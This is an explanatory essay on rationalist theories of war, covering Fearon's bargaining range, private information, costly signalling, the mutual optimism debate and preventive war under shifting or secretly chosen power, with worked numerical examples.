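# Private information and misread capability growth as causes of war

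## Why states fight when a settlement would cost both less

Most wars between states grow out of a dispute over something the two sides could in principle have shared, such as a province, a sea passage or influence over a weaker neighbour. Political scientists who treat war as bargaining start from the fact that fighting kills people, wrecks property and uses up money, so the two sides together end up with less than they had before. Whatever terms the war ends on, they could have agreed to the same terms at the start and kept what the fighting destroyed. Governments know this and still go to war. One set of explanations is that a government cannot tell how strong its rival is, or how fast that rival is growing.

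The political scientist James Fearon gave the puzzle its standard form in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Some scholars answer it by arguing that leaders are irrational, others that leaders enjoy the gains of war while soldiers and citizens bear the costs. Fearon thinks both answers have merit, but he asks more narrowly whether two states could fight even if each acted as a single, rational decision maker who counted every cost.

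Many familiar explanations of war do not show why states fight when both would do better by settling. Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of international relations, traced war to anarchy, the absence of any world government that could punish the use of force. Fearon accepts that nothing stops states from fighting if they wish to. But if fighting brings losses whatever the outcome, the freedom to use force does not explain why anyone chooses it over a deal. A government's expectation that it would gain more than it lost does not explain the choice either, because it would have gained still more by getting the same result without war. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, compares the stakes to a pie that shrinks once the fighting starts. Some division of the larger pie would usually have given each side a bigger slice than it ends up with.

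### The bargaining range

Fearon's model has two states, A and B, and a prize of size 1, such as a stretch of territory. A receives a share x of the prize and B receives 1 − x. If they fight, A wins with probability p and the winner takes everything. War costs A cA and B cB. Both costs are greater than zero and measured in the same units as the prize, so a cost of 0.2 is as bad for a state as losing a fifth of the territory. States with little to win from each other therefore have high costs in these units, even if neither expects much damage.

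A's expected value from war is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − cA, which equals p − cA. B's is 1 − p − cB. A does better in peace whenever x is above p − cA. B does better in peace whenever 1 − x is above 1 − p − cB, which means x is below p + cB. Both sides therefore do better under any settlement between p − cA and p + cB, called the bargaining range, than by fighting. The range's width is cA + cB, the total cost of the war, so it always exists because both costs are positive.

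The balance of strength determines where the range lies, but not how wide it is. Suppose A would win with probability 0.7, and war would cost A 0.1 and B 0.15. The range runs from 0.6 to 0.85. If A holds only 0.4 of the territory today, it is what Powell calls a dissatisfied state, one that would rather fight than accept the status quo. That alone does not cause a war, because A would accept any share above 0.6, and B, the weaker side, would rather let A have as much as 0.85 than fight.

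Fearon also illustrates the idea with money. Two players can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. Either can instead start a fight, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole $100. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 − $20 = $30 to each player. Neither should accept less than $30, but every split from $31/$69 to $69/$31 leaves both better off than a fight would. The bargaining range, from $30 to $70 for either player, is $40 wide, which equals the combined cost of fighting. Fighting has a positive expected value for each player, but both would do better with an even split of $50 each. Saying that "the expected gains outweighed the costs" therefore does little to explain why they would fight.

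### What the result assumes

The states must be able to divide the prize finely enough that both prefer some division to war. Fearon doubts that this condition often fails. Disputes usually involve many issues, and governments can even out a deal with money or concessions on other matters. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Where only two outcomes are possible, the parties could still take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done with construction contracts. But nobody proposed that two princes alternate on the Spanish throne, the dispute that set off the Franco-Prussian War of 1870. Fearon blames such failures more on custom and domestic politics than on the prize itself. Powell goes further and argues that even when a prize is truly indivisible,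 there are agreements both sides prefer to war, but the states have no way to bind themselves to one.

Fearon also assumes that leaders do not seek out risk, meaning roughly that they like a guaranteed half of what is in dispute at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. If leaders dislike risk, the range of deals both sides would accept is wider, and it would exist even if war cost nothing. A leader who enjoyed the gamble might reject every deal, but would resemble a compulsive gambler who repeatedly stakes the state's survival. Fearon can think of few such leaders, though Hitler may have been one. Powell holds that the costs of fighting leave a range of acceptable deals even for states that like risk.

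The last assumption is that there is one true probability of victory, but the players may not know it. Suppose each player in the $100 game feels certain of winning. Each then values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 gives both of them $80. Scholars call it mutual optimism when the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 100 percent. If each player instead puts its own chance at 60 percent, each values the fight at $40, and both would accept any split that gives each at least $40. Once both estimates pass 70 percent, no split satisfies both.

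Fearon replies that if two sides disagree about their chances of winning, they cannot both be right. A rational leader knows that there is one true probability, even if nobody can say what it is, and therefore that some deal must be better for both sides than war. Leaders who disagree about the odds cannot see this bargaining range, and Fearon must then explain why they cannot resolve the disagreement by talking.

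### Two explanations that survive

Fearon finds two explanations for why states fight when both would do better to settle. One is private information combined with an incentive to misrepresent it. Each government knows things about its own strength and willingness to fight that its rival does not, and sharing them would reveal deals that both prefer to war. But each also wants good terms, so it has a reason to bluff or conceal what it knows, and its rival has little reason to believe what it says.

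The other explanation is a commitment problem. Two governments may agree exactly about who is stronger and still fight, because a state cannot bind itself today to terms it will later have the power and motive to break. A state that expects to grow weaker may therefore start a preventive war, fighting now because it fears the terms it would have to accept later.

Better information relieves only one of these problems, and it can even expose the other. In Powell's account of the 1930s, British leaders did not know how much Hitler wanted, and Britain and France made ever larger concessions in the hope that one would be enough. After Germany occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia, British leaders grew more confident that they faced an opponent they were unwilling to satisfy, so uncertainty was falling as war came closer. Similarly, uncertainty may explain how long civil wars start, but it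 is a poor explanation of why they continue. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, and Powell cites later work by Fearon which found that after a few years the fighters typically understand each other's capabilities and resolve quite well.

### Strength, growth and bias

"Uncertainty about a rival" covers at least three conditions that people often treat as one: not knowing how strong the rival is now, not knowing how fast it is growing, and misjudging its strength or growth through bias or poor reasoning.

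Present strength is the current value of p. A state's chance of winning depends on its weapons, but also on its war plans and tactics, how long its population will tolerate the fighting, and what other countries will do. A government usually knows more about these things in its own country than any foreigner does. It also knows more about its own willingness to fight, which enters the model through the cost terms. Two states can therefore agree on p and still go to war, because A does not know how much B would concede before fighting.

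Growth affects p in later years, and so where the bargaining range will lie by then. A state's capability trajectory is the path and speed of that growth. A general staff might count a neighbour's tanks correctly but badly misjudge how many its factories will build over the next five years. It might also have good figures for the neighbour's population and industry but little idea of how well its army fights. Someone in a state's government usually knows roughly what its army has today. But growth depends partly on budgets not yet voted and inventions not yet made, so a rising state may not know its own trajectory, and then it could not reveal it even if it wanted to.

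Scholars disagree on whether a mistake about the future counts as misperception. *Misperception and the Causes of War* (1983) does not count wrong expectations about the future, but allows that they may matter in their own right. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, uses the word more broadly to include miscalculated consequences and misjudgments of how others will react. The broad usage is more convenient for comparing cases. It treats any wrong estimate of a rival as a misperception, whatever produced it.

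Fearon gives three reasons why two governments might disagree about who would win a war. Emotion may lead leaders to believe patriotic claims that their own soldiers are braver. Analysts with the same facts may reach different conclusions because war is complicated and their ability to reason about it is limited, which economists call bounded rationality. Or one side may have information that the other lacks. Only private information fits a strict definition of rationality, under which two people who know the same things should arrive at the same probability. The historian Geoffrey Blainey, who argued that wars usually begin when nations disagree about their relative strength, attributed much of the disagreement to "moods which cannot be grounded in fact." By Fearon's standard, that explanation describes bias and has little to do with private information.

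Fearon suspects that poor reasoning may be a bigger cause of disagreements about strength than private information. His rough test is that if hidden capabilities often had a large effect on the odds of victory, a rational leader whose opponent refused to back down would infer that the opponent was stronger than expected, and diplomatic records should include examples of this reasoning. Fearon knew of no clear instance in any international crisis, although leaders very commonly revise their views of an opponent's willingness to fight. This is one scholar's impression of the records rather than a systematic count, but it is a reason not to blame every bad estimate on secrecy. The distinction also affects the remedy, because inspectors can help a government that lacks facts, but a government that misreads the facts it already has may misread new ones too.

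It is hard to tell after the event whether secrecy or bias caused a misjudgment. Jervis asks whether historians should judge a belief against what later proved true or against the evidence available at the time. The two tests often give different results. Shortly after Hitler took power, Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, concluded that Germany would rearm as fast as possible to overturn the existing order. He was right, but Jervis sees no clear sign that he reasoned better or had more evidence than the military officials who disagreed. Similarly, a leader who thinks an event 90 percent likely has not necessarily made a mistake if it does not happen. Jervis also points out that only a war can reveal the true military balance.

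War can occur without anyone misperceiving anything. Jervis notes that a state may knowingly fight against the odds if it would gain a lot by winning and losing would leave it little worse off than conceding. Governments can also misjudge a rival badly and never fight it, since an exaggerated estimate may lead only to an arms race or a diplomatic crisis.

Power transition theory, an older account of rising and declining states, was founded by A. F. K. Organski in 1958. He argued that peace is safest when one state clearly dominates, and that the danger is greatest when a rising state that dislikes the existing order catches up with the leader. The theory focuses on the distribution of power and whether the challenger is satisfied, and gives little weight to what each government knows. It would predict much the same danger for two governments that understood each other perfectly as for two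 that were guessing. The historical evidence for the theory is also disputed. Lebow and Valentino (2009), in *Lost in transition*, found little support for its main predictions. They found that power transitions are rare, have mostly been peaceful, and are more often the result of wars than the cause. Reed (2003), in *Information, Power, and War*, kept the idea that near-equality is dangerous but explained it with a bargaining model in which a challenger does not know what the defender would accept. Reed found that this uncertainty is greatest when the two states are close to equal in power.

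## Models of hidden strength

Blainey claimed, before there were formal models of the idea, that wars usually begin when nations disagree about their relative strength. Fearon thought the disagreement itself needed explaining. If each general staff knows things about its own army that the other does not, each should realise that its estimate of the odds leaves out what the other knows. The two could then pool their information and settle. An explanation of war therefore has to show both that a government lacked information about its rival and why the rival did not supply it. Scholars of lawsuits changed their minds in a similar way. They first explained costly trials by the two parties' different expectations of the verdict, and later traced those expectations to facts that each party held privately about the strength of its case.

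Fearon's other correction was that war can start without a disagreement about strength, because a government can also misjudge how willing its rival is to fight. Many familiar explanations of particular wars cite this kind of misjudgment. Japanese leaders in 1941 are said to have underestimated American willingness to fight a long war in the Pacific. North Korea did not expect the United States to defend the South, and the United States then did not expect China to defend the North.

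### A gamble over an offer

This example shows how hidden strength can lead to war even if both sides reason correctly. A and B dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. B knows whether its army is weak or strong, but A does not. A would win with probability 0.7 against a weak B and 0.4 against a strong one. A makes one offer, and B either accepts it or goes to war.

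A weak B would win a war with probability 0.3, so fighting is worth 30 − 10 = 20 to it, and it will accept any offer of 20 or more. A strong B would win with probability 0.6, so fighting is worth 50 and it will accept nothing less. For A, war is worth 60 against a weak B and 30 against a strong one. Only two offers make sense:

| A's offer | What A gets if B is weak | What A gets if B is strong |
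|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 (B accepts) | 50 (B accepts) |
| 20 | 80 (B accepts) | 30 (war) |

An offer between 20 and 50 would give a weak B more than it needs, but a strong B would still fight. Either type would fight if offered less than 20.

The low offer gives A 30 more than the safe offer of 50 if B is weak and 20 less if B is strong. A therefore does better on average with the low offer if it thinks the chance that B is strong is below 0.6. At 0.3, for example, the low offer is worth 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 30 = 65 on average, compared with 50 for the safe offer, so A knowingly accepts a 30 percent risk of war. A does not want a war, but the low offer is its best choice given what it knows. If it had known that B was strong, it would have offered 50, and the two states would have kept the 20 that the war destroys.

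*Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (Slantchev and Tarar, 2011) gives the general formula for the tipping point. It equals the difference between a strong B's chance of winning and a weak B's, divided by the sum of that difference and the total cost of the war as a share of the stake. Here that is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6. If war cost each side only 1, the tipping point would rise to about 0.94, and A would gamble unless it was almost sure that B was strong. If a strong B's chance of winning were only 0.05 higher than a weak B's, the tipping point would fall to 0.2. Hidden strength therefore matters much more when the cost of war is low and the hidden part would change the odds substantially.

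In practice, B's strength could fall anywhere within a range, so A must choose how much to demand. A larger demand gains A more if B gives way, but it also makes war more likely. Political scientists call this the risk-return trade-off.

Uncertainty about a state's willingness to fight can also cause war, even when both sides agree on the odds. Suppose both states know that A would win with probability 0.5 and that war would cost A 10, but A does not know whether war would cost B 10 or 40. A low-cost B will accept no less than 40, while a high-cost B will accept 10. Offering 40 leaves A with a certain 60. Offering 10 leaves A with 90 if B's costs are high, but leads to a war worth 40 to A if they are low. A again stands to gain 30 or lose 20, so it gambles whenever it puts the chance of facing the low-cost B below 0.6. Fearon proved more generally that when A is uncertain about B's costs,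 A's best demand always carries some risk of war, provided that A's own costs of fighting are low enough.

### Why a strong state cannot just say so

A strong B in the first example would like A to know that it is strong before A makes its offer, but it cannot convince A just by saying so. If A believed such claims and offered 50 to any B that made one, a weak B would also claim to be strong and receive 50 instead of 20. A can foresee this, so it learns nothing from the claim and makes the offer it would have made anyway.

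Economists call a statement of this kind cheap talk, meaning that it carries no penalty and binds nobody. Fearon added it to the model by letting B announce anything before A moved. As long as A does not choose its demand at random, it makes the same demand whatever B announces, and the risk of war is the same as if B had kept silent. Fearon's formal proof is for uncertainty about B's costs, but the same reasoning applies to strength, because every kind of B wants to send whichever message brings the best offer. Cheap talk can, however, carry information in some other kinds of bargaining, and a state that expects many similar disputes may tell the truth to protect its reputation.

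The July crisis of 1914 is a real example of this problem, although the hidden information concerned willingness to fight more than strength. German leaders had secretly backed Austria's plan to crush Serbia, and they badly needed to know whether Russia would fight. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate Austrian threats or military action against Serbia. The warning made little impression because German leaders knew that Russia would want to sound determined whether or not it was. Three days earlier, Gottlieb von Jagow, the German foreign secretary, had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg."

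Germany was misleading others at the same time. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, feared that if the extent of German support for Austria came out, Germany would look like the aggressor, which would cost him support at home and turn British opinion against him. He therefore avoided asking Britain directly what it would do in a war, and he pretended to go along with a British proposal for a mediation conference. Fearon suggests that, as a result, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when Austria and Germany would have found it much harder to back down.

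### Signals that cost something

If words are too easy to say to be believed, a government can instead do something that uses up resources or carries political risk. Fearon lists five common methods: building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops in a foreign country, and making public commitments that would hurt the government politically at home if it broke them. Such a signal separates strong states from weak ones only if a weak state would not find it worth copying.

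The worked example shows how demanding that condition is. As it stands, a strong B gains nothing by being believed, because an informed A would offer it 50 and it can already get 50 by fighting. Suppose instead that once A knows B's strength, they evenly split the 20 that peace saves them. A weak B would then receive 30 and a strong B 60. A weak B would gain 30 by passing for strong, so it would copy any signal that cost less than 30. A strong B would gain only 10 by being believed, since it could get 50 by fighting. No signal that costs both kinds of B the same amount can work, because a weak B would copy any such signal that a strong B was willing to send.

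A risk of war can work as a signal of strength, because war is worse for a weak B than for a strong one. Suppose a mobilisation has a 75 percent chance of starting a war, and convinces A that B is strong if war does not follow. A weak B that mobilised would expect 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 60 = 30, which is no better than admitting its weakness. A strong B would expect 0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 60 = 52.5, slightly more than it gets from fighting outright. The signal is believable only because a strong B that sends it ends up at war three times out of four.

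Fearon concludes that costly signals do not in general remove the risk of war by miscalculation, and may even increase it, because a rational state may run a real risk of an unwanted war to show that it would fight if it had to. The danger grows if both sides think striking first gives a large advantage. Fearon argues that European leaders believed this in 1914, so relatively few costly signals were enough to commit both sides to war.

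States sometimes use war itself as a signal. A rising state whose claims nobody believes may look for a fight to prove its strength, and a state that others see as declining may fight to show that it is not. Small states and groups have fought wars they expected to lose, as Finland did against the Soviet Union and the Chechens did against Russia, and one explanation is that they wanted a reputation for being hard to subdue. Scholars have sometimes explained the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam similarly, as attempts to stop other countries from concluding that the United States was reluctant to use force.

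### Boasting and hiding

So far B has only wanted to look strong. Governments do exaggerate their strength, because a rival that believes them may make concessions or drop a challenge. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his country's missile strength in the late 1950s. But governments also hide real strength, which seems odd if looking strong brings better terms.

A government may hide its strength because revealing a military advantage can destroy it. Explaining how it planned to win a war would help its rival prepare and reduce its own chance of winning. Fearon describes this as a trade-off between influencing the bargaining now and keeping the advantage of a first strike later. Japan faced this trade-off before its war with Russia in 1904, because it could not have shown the Russians how well it was likely to fight without revealing part of the reason. A government may also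 hide its willingness to fight to avoid looking like the aggressor, as Bethmann did.

How a government weighs these two motives should depend on how much value a capability loses when a rival learns of it. States should therefore tend to display weapons such as battleships, which are just as useful after a rival has counted their guns, and hide such things as plans for a surprise attack, which are worth much less once the rival has read them. A rival that sees only what is on display will then underestimate a state whose main advantage lies in its plans, training or intelligence. But Fearon noted in 1995 that nobody had yet properly worked out the theory of concealed capabilities, and he offered it only as a plausible explanation of some disagreements about strength.

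Hiding and boasting also make each other more effective. If strong states never hid their strength, rivals could infer that a state showing no evidence of strength was weak. Because some strong states do hide it, rivals cannot draw that conclusion, and a weak state can claim to have strengths that it must keep secret.

### Can two rational states both expect to win?

Private information seems an obvious source of the mutual optimism that Blainey described. If each side knows its own strengths but not its rival's, both can have good reason to be confident. Scholars have long disputed whether rational governments could go to war for this reason.

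The dispute starts from two ideas in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice. Fearon uses the economist John Harsanyi's strict standard of rationality, under which people disagree about the odds only if they have different information. In 1976, Robert Aumann went further and showed that two rational people who start with the same beliefs and then see different evidence cannot "agree to disagree." If their estimates are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, both know that the other knows them, and so on, then the estimates must be equal. Someone who learns that an equally rational person disagrees has learned something about that person's evidence, and should adjust their own estimate.

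*Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay, 2007) applies this reasoning to war and illustrates it with dice. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. They then hold a contest only if both agree to it. The player with the higher number gains 1, the other loses 1, and each pays a small fee to play.

If Alice thinks only about her own die, she will want to play with a 4, 5 or 6, because Bob's number is probably lower. But Bob is thinking the same way, so he will agree only if he too has at least a 4. A 4 can't beat that, so Alice should play only with a 5 or a 6. Bob can work this out too and will also refuse to play with a 4, which means a 5 can't win either. That leaves only the 6s, and two players with 6s will tie and lose the fee. So neither player should agree to play, whatever they roll. For states, a high roll corresponds to a private report that the army is in excellent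 condition. If a rival with its own private reports is also willing to fight, those reports are probably good too.

Fey and Ramsay proved a general version of this for any game that meets two main conditions. War must happen only if both sides choose to stand firm, and either side must always be able to choose a settlement instead. If both sides chose war in some circumstances, each side's chance of winning, averaged over those circumstances, would have to be at least as large as its share of the settlement plus its cost of fighting. The two sides' chances of winning sum to one, and so do their shares of the settlement. Adding the two requirements together would therefore make one at least as large as one plus the total cost of the war, which is impossible. They found that the result also holds under some kinds of faulty reasoning, such as ignoring bad news.

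Slantchev and Tarar accept the proof but argue that its conditions rule out war for the wrong reason. Suppose a settlement gives one state 80 and the other 20, when each could expect 25 from a war. The second state would rather fight, but under Fey and Ramsay's rules it cannot, because war needs both sides to stand firm and the first state will choose the settlement to keep its 80. A real war, unlike a bet, can start without the consent of both sides. Peace holds in this example even though neither state is uncertain about anything. Slantchev and Tarar therefore argue that we cannot learn much about optimism from a theorem whose rules allow one state to force peace on another that prefers to fight.

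Fey and Ramsay had anticipated part of this. They objected that war occurs in the usual bargaining models only because the rules end the talks once B refuses an offer. In the worked example, when B refuses 20, A learns that B is strong. A would then much prefer to offer 50, and could do so if it had a hotline to B's capital.

Slantchev and Tarar have two answers to this. The first is that with more than two possible strengths, A may still be optimistic after a refusal. Suppose B is equally likely to be weak, middling or very strong, with a 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 probability of winning, and that war costs each side 10 out of 100. A's best opening offer is 15, which only a weak B will accept. If B refuses, A knows that B is not weak, but A's best next offer is only 40, which a very strong B will also refuse. The second is that A would have no reason to make concessions if a hotline always worked.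 A could stop a war at the last moment by proposing more talks, so B could not end the talks by attacking, and A could go on making worthless offers forever.

In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011), Fey and Ramsay reply that their original conditions were a thought experiment, not a realistic picture of a crisis. They then drop the condition that both sides must agree to fight, and conclude that even if either side can start a war, mutual optimism is neither always necessary for war nor always enough to cause it. They compare this to an office shared by two students, either of whom can switch on the light. Both may be in when the light is on, but it would also be on if only one of them were there, just as one side's optimism can be enough for war.

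In one model, war breaks out although neither side is optimistic. A state deciding whether to attack knows that its decision matters only if its rival holds back, since otherwise there will be a war anyway. A rival that holds back is probably weak, so a state may attack even if it thinks its own chances are poor.

Much of the disagreement is over the definition of mutual optimism. Slantchev and Tarar call A optimistic when it thinks B is probably weak enough to accept a low offer. By that definition, war happens in their model if and only if both sides are optimistic. Fey and Ramsay call this definition misleading. They say mutual optimism requires that both sides have private information and that their expected gains from war add up to more than the whole prize, so that no division could satisfy both.

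Whether the worked example counts as mutual optimism can depend on this choice. If A puts the chance that B is strong at 0.3, it gives itself a 61 percent chance of victory, which makes war worth 51 to it. War is worth 50 to a strong B. The total is 101, so no division of 100 satisfies both, although Fey and Ramsay would still object that A has no private information. If A instead puts the chance at 0.5, war is worth only 45 to it, the total falls to 95, and A would rather give B half the prize than fight for certain. Yet A still makes the low offer, because B may be weak, and a strong B still responds with war. The two sides' estimates of their own chances of victory, 55 and 60 percent, still add up to more than 100 percent, so this second case is mutual optimism in the ordinary sense but not in Fey and Ramsay's.

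Slantchev and Tarar seem to have the stronger argument in practice, since states can and do start wars alone. Both pairs accept that private information can lead to war. But Fey and Ramsay's point about one-sided optimism is useful for reading history, because it means that a historian can blame a war on hidden strength even if only one government was overconfident and gambled on its rival's weakness.

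The diplomatic record also gives reason to be careful with the dice argument. The argument requires leaders to treat a rival's willingness to fight as evidence of the rival's strength, and Fearon could not find a clear example of leaders reasoning this way. If they rarely do, mutual optimism may survive in practice even where fully rational players would give it up, and the resulting wars would be caused as much by poor reasoning as by secrecy.

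### When no form of negotiation can guarantee peace

In the worked example, A makes one offer and B must accept it or fight. Real crises have no fixed rules. Governments exchange counteroffers, bring in mediators and break off talks, so a better procedure might seem able to remove the risk of war. Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011), asked whether any procedure could.

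Fey and Ramsay use a theorem from economics called the revelation principle to study all possible negotiations at once. For any negotiation, one can design a simpler procedure with the same outcome, in which each state privately reports how strong it is and has no reason to lie. So if no such procedure can keep the peace, no negotiation can. To suit international politics, Fey and Ramsay add the condition that a state can always reject a settlement and fight.

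A bargaining procedure that always avoids war must give a weak state the same terms, on average, as a strong one. If strong states got more, weak states would claim to be strong, and without any risk of war, nothing would deter them.

Whether states can accept such equal treatment depends on what they are uncertain about. They can accept it if they know the odds of victory and are unsure only about each other's costs. An arbitrator could then give each state a share equal to its chance of winning, without knowing either state's costs. In the example where A wins with probability 0.5, each state gets 50, and even a B with low costs prefers 50 to a war worth 40.

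Uncertainty about strength is harder to deal with. In the original example, a strong B will not accept less than 50, so a weak B must get 50 as well, leaving 50 for A. But if A puts the chance that B is strong at 0.3, it expects 51 from war and will refuse. By Fey and Ramsay's formula, the combined cost of war would have to be at least 21 for peace to be guaranteed. Here it is 20, so no mediator, summit or sequence of offers can guarantee peace. In their account, Egypt and Syria faced this kind of uncertainty before the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. They did not doubt that Israel would defend itself, but they were unsure how well its army would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts.

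An outsider can sometimes make up the difference. In the example, a third country that added 1 to the prize could give A 51 and B 50, and neither would have a reason to fight. The necessary payment can be much larger, and it can approach the value of the whole prize when the losses from war would be very small.

States may not choose a peaceful procedure even where one exists. Suppose war costs each side 15 instead of 10. The total cost is now 30, well above the critical level, and a fixed settlement of 50 each would keep the peace whatever B's strength. But if A can make a single final offer instead, it does better to offer B 15, the least that a weak B would accept. A then gets 67 on average instead of 50, but the 30 percent risk of war returns.

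## Models of hidden growth

In the models of hidden strength, each side's chance of winning stays the same while the two sides bargain. Real states grow at different rates and build up their armies, so a government also has to consider how strong its rival will be later. A state that expects to decline may fight while it is still ahead. This can happen even if both governments can predict the future perfectly, so the easiest case to begin with is one in which nothing is hidden.

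### Why a declining state might attack

A declining state and a rising one divide 100 this year and another 100 next year. If they fight this year, each loses 10 and the winner takes the full 100 in both years. The declining state would win with probability 0.7, so war now is worth 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 to it and 50 to the rising state. Both would do better by splitting each year's 100 into 70 and 30, which would give them 140 and 60.

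Suppose both governments know that the declining state's chance of winning will drop to 0.1 next year. A war next year would then be worth 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0 to that state. The rising state can therefore take all of next year's 100 without provoking a fight, whatever it promised earlier. The most it can offer in advance to make up for this is all of this year's 100. Peace is therefore worth at most 100 to the declining state, so it attacks.

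If the declining state's chance of winning will drop only to 0.5, a war next year would be worth 40 to it, so the rising state will have to leave it at least that much. Peace can then be worth as much as 140 to the declining state, and it has no reason to attack. With these numbers, it has a reason to attack only if its chance of winning will drop below 0.4.

The logic comes from Fearon and Powell. Writers on preventive war had often argued that a declining state might reasonably strike first. Fearon asked why the rising state, which does not want a war while it is weak, would not buy its rival off. He answered that the rising state cannot bind itself to honour the deal once it is strong. This argument does not require the declining state to fear an attack, since in the example nobody would fight next year on either path. In Powell's version, the weaker state must promise its temporarily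 strong rival at least as much as the rival could secure by force, but if power shifts far enough and fast enough, the weaker state is certain to want to break that promise.

Speed matters because the rising state can concede only a limited amount at a time. If the same drop from 0.7 to 0.1 took thirty years, the rising state could compensate its rival for each year's small loss.

Fearon thinks preventive motives have mattered more in practice than the fear of a surprise attack. He cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Powell extended the idea to two other situations. One is a contest in which striking first brings a large advantage, since a state that waits gives that advantage to its opponent. The other is a dispute over something that affects future strength, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. Leventoğlu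 and Slantchev (2007) object that none of these versions meets Blainey's requirement that an explanation of why wars start should also help explain why they end.

### Not knowing how fast a rival will grow

Now suppose the declining state does not know which path its rival is on. It thinks its chance of winning a war next year is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, so next year's peace is worth either 0 or 40 to it, an average of 20. Peace is worth at most 120 in total, less than the 130 it expects from war, so it attacks, even though half the time the growth was harmless and a deal would have held.

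The declining state's reasoning is sound, and its estimate of even odds may be correct. With these numbers, it should attack whenever it thinks the chance of the steep drop is above one in four. A slowly growing rival cannot reassure it just by saying that it is growing slowly, because a fast-growing rival would say the same. If the rival does not know how fast it will grow, even complete openness would leave the declining state uncertain.

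In this example, overestimating a rival's growth can cause a war, but underestimating it can prevent one. A declining state that sees only a 10 percent chance of the steep drop values peace at up to 136 and does not attack. If the steep drop then comes, the state has missed its best chance to fight and has to accept whatever terms its rival offers.

### Growth that a state chooses

So far, the shift in power has been exogenous, meaning that it comes from outside the contest between the two states, as when one country's economy grows faster than the other's. A shift is endogenous if a state causes it, for example by paying for a weapons programme. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts are endogenous, and that this changes the theory considerably.

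Suppose the rising state in the example can choose how fast to grow, and its rival can see the choice. If it chooses fast growth, the rival attacks and the rising state ends up with 50. If it chooses slow growth, it can keep the peace by conceding 90 this year and 40 next year, which leaves it with 70. The prospect of a preventive war therefore deters it from choosing fast growth.

But if the rival cannot see the choice, the rising state has a reason to cheat. If the rival trusted it and accepted the 90 this year, a rising state that had secretly chosen fast growth could keep 10 this year and all 100 next year. The rival knows this, so it has reason to worry even when the rising state has chosen slow growth. War may follow because the rising state cannot commit itself to slow growth and its rival cannot check which it chose. Fearon had noted that private information could make commitment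 problems worse in this way, but his own model of preventive war left it out.

Debs and Monteiro's claim that most sudden shifts are a matter of choice is plausible, because a government can double its army in a year, but not its population or industry. Slow economic growth still adds up. An economy that grows 3 percent a year faster than another doubles in relative size in about 24 years.

A sudden military shift can be a result of war rather than a cause, because armies grow quickly when countries mobilise for a war that has already begun. And if a threat deters a state from arming, the shift never happens, so it does not appear in the historical record.

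### A model of secret arming

In Debs and Monteiro's basic model, two states have a prize of size 1 to divide in each of two periods. One state, the target, secretly decides whether to pay for new weapons, which will be ready only in the second period. Its rival then receives an intelligence report, which detects arming with probability ps and never gives a false alarm.

After reading the report, the rival either starts a preventive war, which stops any arming, or offers the target a share of the prize. If the two stay at peace, in the second period the rival offers the target just enough to stop it from fighting, which is more if the target has its new weapons. A preventive war here only keeps the target at its old strength, whereas in the first example it settles who owns the prize from then on.

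Three quantities determine what happens:

- The effect of arming, E, is how much more the target will get in the second period if it has the weapons.
- The cost of preventive war, C, is everything the two sides together lose by fighting in the first period. It all falls on the rival, because the rival makes the offers and would otherwise have kept what peace saves.
- The cost of arming, K, is what the target pays for the programme.

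If E is smaller than K, the target does not arm. If E is larger than K but smaller than C, the target arms and the rival tolerates it, because a war would cost more than it saved. War becomes a danger when E is larger than both.

Suppose E is 0.4, C is 0.2 and K is 0.1. With perfect intelligence, the rival would discover any arming and respond by attacking. The target would spend 0.1 and gain nothing, so it does not arm and there is no war. Imperfect intelligence can also keep the peace. An undetected programme gains the target 0.4, so the target still has no reason to arm if (1 − ps) × 0.4 is no more than 0.1, which means ps must be at least 0.75.

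If ps is lower, neither side can settle on one course of action. If the target never armed, the rival would not attack without evidence, and the target would then do well to arm. But if the target always armed, the rival would always attack, and arming would be a waste of money. In game theory, the solution is for each side to act unpredictably, with odds that leave the other side indifferent between its two options. Debs and Monteiro derive these odds:

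- The target arms with probability q = 1 / (ps + (1 − ps) × E / C).
- After a report that shows nothing, the rival holds back with probability r = K / ((1 − ps) × E).
- The total probability of war is 1 − (1 − q × ps) × r, because peace requires both that the report shows nothing and that the rival then holds back.

If ps = 0.5, the target arms in 40 out of 60 such disputes. Intelligence reveals the programme in 20 of these, and the rival attacks each time. In the other 40 disputes, intelligence reveals nothing. The target is arming in half of them, but the rival cannot tell which. It attacks in 20, hitting 10 targets that are arming and 10 that are not. In total, 40 of the 60 disputes (67 percent) end in war, and a quarter of these wars are mistaken preventive wars, fought against a state that was not arming.

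The results for other levels of intelligence, rounded to whole percentages, are as follows:

| Chance of detecting arming (ps) | Target arms | Rival attacks without evidence | War | Share of wars that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 56% | 69% | 72% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 50% | 67% | 25% |
| 0.7 | 77% | 17% | 62% | 6% |
| 0.75 or more | 0% | 0% | 0% | no wars |

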